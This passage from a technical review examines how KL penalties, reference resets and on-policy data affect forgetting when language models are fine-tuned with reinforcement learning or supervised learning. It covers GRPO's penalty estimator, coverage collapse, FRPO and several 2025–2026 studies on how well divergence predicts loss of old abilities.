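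$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\big[(1-y)\nabla\log\hat\pi(a|s)\big] = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\nabla\log\hat\pi(a|s) = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

The part without y averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. The remaining part is the gradient of the forward KL divergence. A developer can therefore plot an estimate of reverse KL while the updates follow the gradient of forward KL.

The difference matters most for tokens the original model would almost never write. Suppose there are only two tokens and the new policy chooses each half the time. The table shows how strongly each penalty pulls the log-odds back with a coefficient of 1.

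| Original probability of the rarer token | Pull of reverse KL | Pull of GRPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001% | 3.45 | 0.50 |

The pull of reverse KL keeps growing as the token becomes less likely under the original model, while the pull of GRPO's penalty levels off at 0.5. If such tokens are mistakes, GRPO discourages them much less than the formula suggests.

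The order reverses for a behaviour that the new policy has almost abandoned. If the original model chose a token 90% of the time and the new one chooses it 1% of the time, GRPO's average pull is 0.89, compared with 0.07 for reverse KL. This stronger pull might help to preserve old behaviour, but almost all of it comes from the 1% of samples that contain the token, where the pull is about 88. A batch of 16 samples would usually contain no such token, and a batch that did would produce a huge update. Zhang and colleagues also warn that wrongly weighted KL terms can make updates unstable.

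Their correction multiplies k₃ by the ratio of the new policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the samples. Right after sampling, this ratio is 1 but its gradient isn't zero, and including that gradient gives the gradient of reverse KL. The ratio also corrects for reusing samples over several updates, as the policy moves away from the one that produced them.

With the correction and a new way of clipping the ratios, the method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, another training recipe, on two competition-mathematics tests. These scores measure the ability being trained, so they don't show whether the corrected penalty preserves other abilities. The penalty also still applies only to training prompts.

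### A fixed reference, a moving reference or none

Zhang and colleagues also periodically replace the reference with a more recent policy, so that the model can move far from where it started. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for doing this. It studies REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm from which PPO and GRPO derive, and proves that a fixed reference can fail to protect even good answers to the training prompts.

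Suppose a model gives the best answer to a question, with reward 1, with probability 1/6. Half the time it gives a slightly worse answer, with reward 0.9, and the remaining third is spread over many wrong answers with reward 0. The average reward is 0.62. REINFORCE raises an answer's logit (its score before the probabilities are normalised) in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 0.06 for the best answer and 0.14 for the slightly worse one. The slightly worse answer's logit therefore rises fast enough that the best answer initially loses probability, even though the average reward is rising.

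This loss becomes extreme in the construction used by Huang and colleagues. The original model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but during training the probability of that answer becomes exponentially small before it recovers, which they call *coverage collapse*. The answers share no parameters and the gradients are exact, so neither interference nor sampling noise can be the cause.

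The theorem holds for a KL penalty of any strength toward the original model, as long as the policy eventually gets close to the highest possible reward. The policy can get that close only if the penalty is weak, and a weak penalty noticeably pulls the policy back toward the original model only after the probability of the best answer has collapsed. The result is a worst case for one specially constructed problem, but Huang and colleagues expect the phenomenon to persist in real training.

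Their remedy is to use a strong penalty but repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round makes a small, safe improvement, and the rounds together can still reach the optimum. On a modified version of the constructed problem, resetting every 100 steps avoided the long plateau that REINFORCE went through with a fixed reference.

Like the repeated rounds in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, resets make the original task count for less each time. For a single decision, if every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 give the original policy no more weight than one run at β = 0.1. In the earlier example with three actions, three rounds at β = 1 lower success at the basic task from 90% to 47.2%, although the divergence within each round can stay moderate.

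The guarantees of Huang and colleagues concern how quickly the model learns the rewarded task, not whether it keeps other abilities.

Their theorem also covers the limiting case, removing the penalty altogether. Developers have less reason to keep the penalty when training on mathematics than they did with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used it to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward, but a program that checks the final answer to a problem is much harder to exploit. The remaining reasons to keep the penalty are that it may make training steadier and may preserve other abilities, which a mathematics score doesn't measure.

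Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model to answer safely, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with no explicit regulariser. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and whether they used LoRA. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved further from their starting points, and the larger models lost less. No run included a penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety or helpfulness one would have preserved.

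### Preparing the original model for later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues draw a different conclusion from these losses. Protection during fine-tuning works only if whoever does the fine-tuning uses it, so they try to make the original model harder to damage. Their method, FRPO, trains a model for the worst later policy Q within a given average divergence of it:

$$\max_{\hat\pi}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi)$$

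Here r is the reward for the behaviour to be protected, such as safety, and π̂ is the model the developer will release. The objective still includes a penalty toward the fixed reference π, but π is the model from before the safety training, so this penalty does nothing to preserve safety later. The minimum over Q is the term meant to preserve safety.

The worst Q has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−r/λ), where λ is smaller the further Q may move. This is the formula for the KL-penalised optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting it turns the first term of the objective into

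$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose two models have an average reward of 0.9, but one earns 0.9 for every answer while the other earns 1 for nine answers in ten and 0 for the tenth. Ordinary training rates them equally, but at λ = 0.2 this formula gives the consistent model 0.9 and the other only 0.45. A failed answer counts about 148 times as much as a fully successful one. This weighting makes sense because a later policy can make a failure that happens 10% of the time happen every time with only 2.3 nats of divergence, and rarer failures take more divergence to amplify.

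Realistic distances would still be too large for a strict worst-case guarantee. Sabbaghi and colleagues allow for up to 0.3 nats per token, because most of their fine-tuned models stayed within that distance. Over a 200-token answer this adds up to 60 nats, enough to make an answer with a probability of one in 10²⁶ the usual answer. In practice they treat λ as a setting to tune. Optimizing an orthogonal objective also doesn't select for the worst policy, so the actual loss should be much smaller than the bound allows.

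FRPO also averages the divergence over the right prompts, which are those the developer uses to measure safety rather than those later used for fine-tuning. But it assumes that the later policy stays close on the safety prompts, and a penalty computed on mathematics problems doesn't ensure this.

Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety under several kinds of later fine-tuning, without harming performance on the new task or requiring more computation than GRPO. They also tested mathematical ability by training models on mathematics and then fine-tuning them to write code. The models trained with FRPO ended with 22% higher accuracy on the MATH benchmark than those trained with GRPO. A developer needs a reward for the ability and has to apply FRPO before releasing the model. Someone who receives only the finished policy doesn't have that reward and can't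 apply the method before release.

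## Language models: does measured divergence predict forgetting?

In experiments reported in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the forward KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot on other tasks, accounting for up to 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The divergence was predictive even though a penalty on the training prompts covers other abilities only indirectly. The new rewards did not depend on the tasks used to measure forgetting, so these experiments test an orthogonal objective in the sense of different prompts.

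The finding doesn't contradict the earlier bound on success rates, which limits the damage on the prompts where the divergence is measured. No comparable bound connects divergence on chemistry questions to accuracy in coding. Any correlation between the two comes from how networks with shared parameters tend to change in training, and experiments have to establish how reliable that tendency is.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

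Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning. SFT trained the model to imitate correct answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models. Reinforcement learning used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

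They trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost unchanged. Those trained by SFT lost more of their old abilities as they did better on the new task, most steeply in mathematics.

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a toy setting. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, with an extra input indicating the task. For digits, any label with the right parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 can be labeled with any even number. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured forgetting by its accuracy on clothing.

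In this toy setting, runs of both methods fell on a single quadratic curve with an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well (0.93), while measures of how far the network's weights had moved did much worse (0.58 at most). For the language models, the R² was 0.71.

Some of the fit in the toy experiment probably reflects how much training each network had received. Each method supplied about 500 points, including checkpoints from partway through training, and the learning rates differed by a factor of up to 300. A higher learning rate or a longer run would raise both divergence and forgetting even if neither caused the other. But this alone doesn't explain why different methods followed the same curve.

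### Ideal labels

Two models can be equally accurate on the new task and very different distances from the original. If the original model succeeds with probability p and the new one with p̂, the forward divergence splits into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = p\ln\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p} + p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+\|\,\hat\pi^+) + (1-p)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-\|\,\hat\pi^-)$$

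where π⁺ and π⁻ are the distributions among correct and among incorrect answers. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) uses this decomposition to separate the divergence that a change in accuracy requires from the rest.

Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each of the five even labels 18% and the odd labels 10% together. A network that raises each even label to 19.8% is 99% accurate and has a divergence of 0.14 nats. A network that gives label 0 a probability of 95% and the other even labels 1% each is just as accurate, but its divergence is 2.01 nats.

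For each image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the original network's. This distribution keeps the network's relative preferences among the correct labels. SFT on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT that labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1 had a much worse trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

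This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters deliberately varied the divergence while keeping the training method fixed. They also used SFT to train networks on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning, and these had the same trade-off as their teacher. The outputs a network learned to produce therefore mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

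However, SFT on the ideal labels requires almost no change to the model, because pre-training had already given every digit a random label of the right parity and this SFT largely continues that training. The experiment therefore supports avoiding unnecessary change, but it doesn't test what happens when a penalty limits a method whose training data require a large change.

Sampling from the ideal distribution is easy for a language model. The original model answers each question several times, and we keep only the correct answers. This works because it preserves the model's relative preferences among those answers. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) included almost exactly this method in its comparison, and the model trained this way forgot a great deal.

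### A correlation of 0.52

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. After each run, they tested the model on the other tasks, plus mathematics and two safety benchmarks. They compared SFT on answers from a much larger Llama model, "Self-SFT" on the original model's own correct answers, and GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05.

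For the two smallest models, they also measured the forward KL divergence on the new task. Each cell below gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the divergence.

| | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 / 52.4 | 34.6 / 39.3 | 25.3 / 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 26.2 / 61.1 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 |
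| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.3 / 4.1 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 / 25.0 | 14.0 / 3.0 | 19.5 / 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 / 47.8 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 29.5 / 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every case, as *RL's Razor* would predict. But in four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52.

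That figure is a Pearson correlation, so it has to be squared, giving about 0.27, to compare it with an R². Both papers measured forward KL on the new task, so the direction of the divergence can't explain the gap. The 0.96 comes from one small network with one new task and one old one, so little besides the amount and kind of training could vary. Chen and colleagues pooled two model families and three tasks with very different scales. On the arithmetic puzzle, GRPO moved Llama by 70.6 nats without any loss, while Self-SFT on general knowledge moved Qwen by 3.0 nats and lost 14 points.

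The correlations in the table are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90 when calculated separately for each task, so pooling the tasks hides much of the relation. But each task has only six runs, and most of the correlation within a task comes from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. The divergence is little help in predicting which kind of SFT will do more harm.

### The role of the model's own samples

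Self-SFT should have been close to ideal because its target was close to the original model, but the trained models moved away from the original and forgot. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question and trained on the correct ones for two epochs. A model can fit those particular answers much more closely than the distribution they came from, and nothing in the data corrects this.

Reinforcement learning trains on samples from the current model, which are called *on-policy* data. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the current model generated at the start of every epoch, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason reinforcement learning preserves old abilities.

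Shenfeld and colleagues analyze a simplified case with a single decision and rewards of 0 or 1. They prove that training converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original if every update fits the current policy's correct answers as closely as the permitted family of policies allows. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet these conditions.

Ordinary gradient steps can depart from that result even without a network. Suppose a policy stored as a table gives two correct answers probabilities of 40% and 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 50%. The closest accurate policy keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. But under REINFORCE the likelier answer gains probability faster, as in the problem that Huang and colleagues constructed, and the ratio is about 30 to 1 by the time the policy is 99% accurate. The reverse KL is still modest, at 0.76 nats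 compared with 0.64 for an equally accurate policy that kept the ratio.

Chen and colleagues instead explain the advantage with a simulation in which one peak of a distribution represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the two had separate peaks, reinforcement learning moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact, while imitation took probability away from the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, imitating only new data drives the weight of the old peak to zero. In both models the peaks compete for probability within one distribution, like the three actions in the earlier example. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for each prompt, so answers to a chemistry question and a coding question don't compete in this way, and the simulation can explain only part of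 the forgetting.

The strongest challenge to the on-policy explanation is that tuning can prevent SFT from forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited the case where SFT had forgotten most, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had lost 38.5 points on other tasks after training on general knowledge. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing on the others. For a Qwen model trained to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 points on the old tasks.

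Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate for Self-SFT, which reduced forgetting but never reached the same accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues searched for settings that limited forgetting and also did well on the new task. Self-distillation, an on-policy method, was less sensitive to the settings, but it could still cause a lot of forgetting when they chose the settings by new-task accuracy alone. On-policy training therefore seems helpful but not necessary for avoiding forgetting. Smaller updates probably also keep a model closer to the original, so these results are compatible with a link between divergence and forgetting.

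### On-policy distillation

On-policy data isn't sufficient either. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and training moves the student's probability for each next token towards a teacher's. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) taught a small model safety behaviour this way and found that it scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than a model distilled from off-policy text. But the outcome depends heavily on the teacher.

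In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and tested them on seven other benchmarks. They measured change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that is always finite. The table shows their results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy changes in percentage points and divergences in hundredths of a nat.

| | Accuracy: mathematics | Accuracy: other tasks | Divergence: mathematics | Divergence: other tasks |
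|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 | −4.5 | 7.70 | 2.63 |
| Reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.2 | 4.06 | 0.34 |
| Distilled from a copy trained by reinforcement | +6.2 | −0.2 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Distilled from a copy trained by SFT | +2.2 | −2.7 | 7.08 | 1.94 |
| Distilled from the Qwen3-8B base model | −1.9 | −2.7 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The student of Qwen3-8B diverged only about a seventh as much on mathematics as the model trained by reinforcement learning, yet it lost 2.7 points on other tasks while the reinforcement-trained model lost none. Divergence on the training task would therefore have wrongly predicted which of the two forgot more. Divergence on the other tasks ranks these five models correctly by forgetting, and Xu and colleagues found it more consistently related to forgetting across all their models.

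One suggested explanation is that a different base model behaves differently in every subject, so imitating it on mathematics shifts parameters that affect everything. Imitating a teacher that has just learned mathematics produces changes more specific to mathematics. This is another case of the shared-parameter problem, this time with measurements. It also makes the better predictor harder to use, because that predictor requires prompts that exercise the abilities at risk.

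### From a predictor to a penalty

Even if divergence on the new task reliably predicts forgetting, penalising it might not prevent forgetting. The divergence may cause forgetting, or it may only reflect how aggressively the model was trained. On-policy data lower the divergence by changing which answers the model learns from, while a penalty leaves the source of the answers unchanged and opposes every departure from the original probabilities, harmful or not.

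The language-model runs in *RL's Razor* can't show whether a KL penalty would help, because none of the reinforcement-learning runs used one. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with and without its penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty was not the main reason for the low forgetting.

Their coefficient was too small to test what a strong penalty can do. If we treat each answer as one decision with a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy under the penalty is the starting policy with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by exp(1/β), then normalised. At β = 0.05 that factor is about 485 million, so a model that starts out right 30% of the time ends up right practically always. Because every correct answer gets the same factor, their probabilities relative to each other don't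 change. The optimum is therefore almost the same policy that on-policy training without a penalty approaches in the simplified theory.

There is more forgetting for a penalty to prevent when the training data don't come from the model itself. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained four models on documents containing new facts, with and without a KL penalty of 0.1. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on synthetic news, its score on hard mathematics fell from 37.2 to 23.9 without the penalty, but only to 36.2 with it. The penalty also reduced how much the model learned, lowering its score on questions about the news from 44.6 to 37.4. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3 to 64.9 with the penalty, slightly worse than the 68.1 without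 it.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also measured the correlation between divergence and forgetting for two models, two sets of documents and two old abilities. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each is based on only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore don't refute the relation, but they suggest that it is much weaker when comparing methods that all learn from documents than when comparing those methods with reinforcement learning.

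Reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the tasks are harder to combine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. With GRPO and no penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 59.3% right after training on each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. A KL penalty computed on the current task's prompts reduced this fall from 10.9 points to 6.5. Across three model sizes, however, the penalty didn't consistently improve final accuracy, and it always slowed learning.

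Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty covers the wrong prompts, and apply the bound from Pinsker's inequality to the divergence on earlier tasks instead. Their method stores no old data and penalises changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, as a proxy for the divergence there. With this method, the average fell by only 2.4 points, and the measured divergence on earlier tasks was much lower than with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Protecting an equally large random set of parameters barely helped. But the method has to track parameters during training on the old tasks, so it can't identify the important ones in a model downloaded after that training.

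All these correlations also concern average losses, which can hide the loss of a particular ability. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the news, its average score on seven benchmarks fell by 8 points, but its score on hard mathematics fell by about half, from 49.9 to 24.5, and its score on one reasoning benchmark rose slightly. The abilities that had improved most from the base model to the released model generally declined most. For three of the four models, the earlier improvement and the later loss had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98. Part of this correlation is an artifact of calculating both differences from the released model's score.

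Joshi and colleagues don't need a predictor because they test old abilities directly while choosing the training settings. To reduce the amount of testing, they also tried using only a small subset of those abilities, and the settings they chose this way were nearly as good. Testing a subset protects an untested ability only if that ability tends to decline along with the tested ones.
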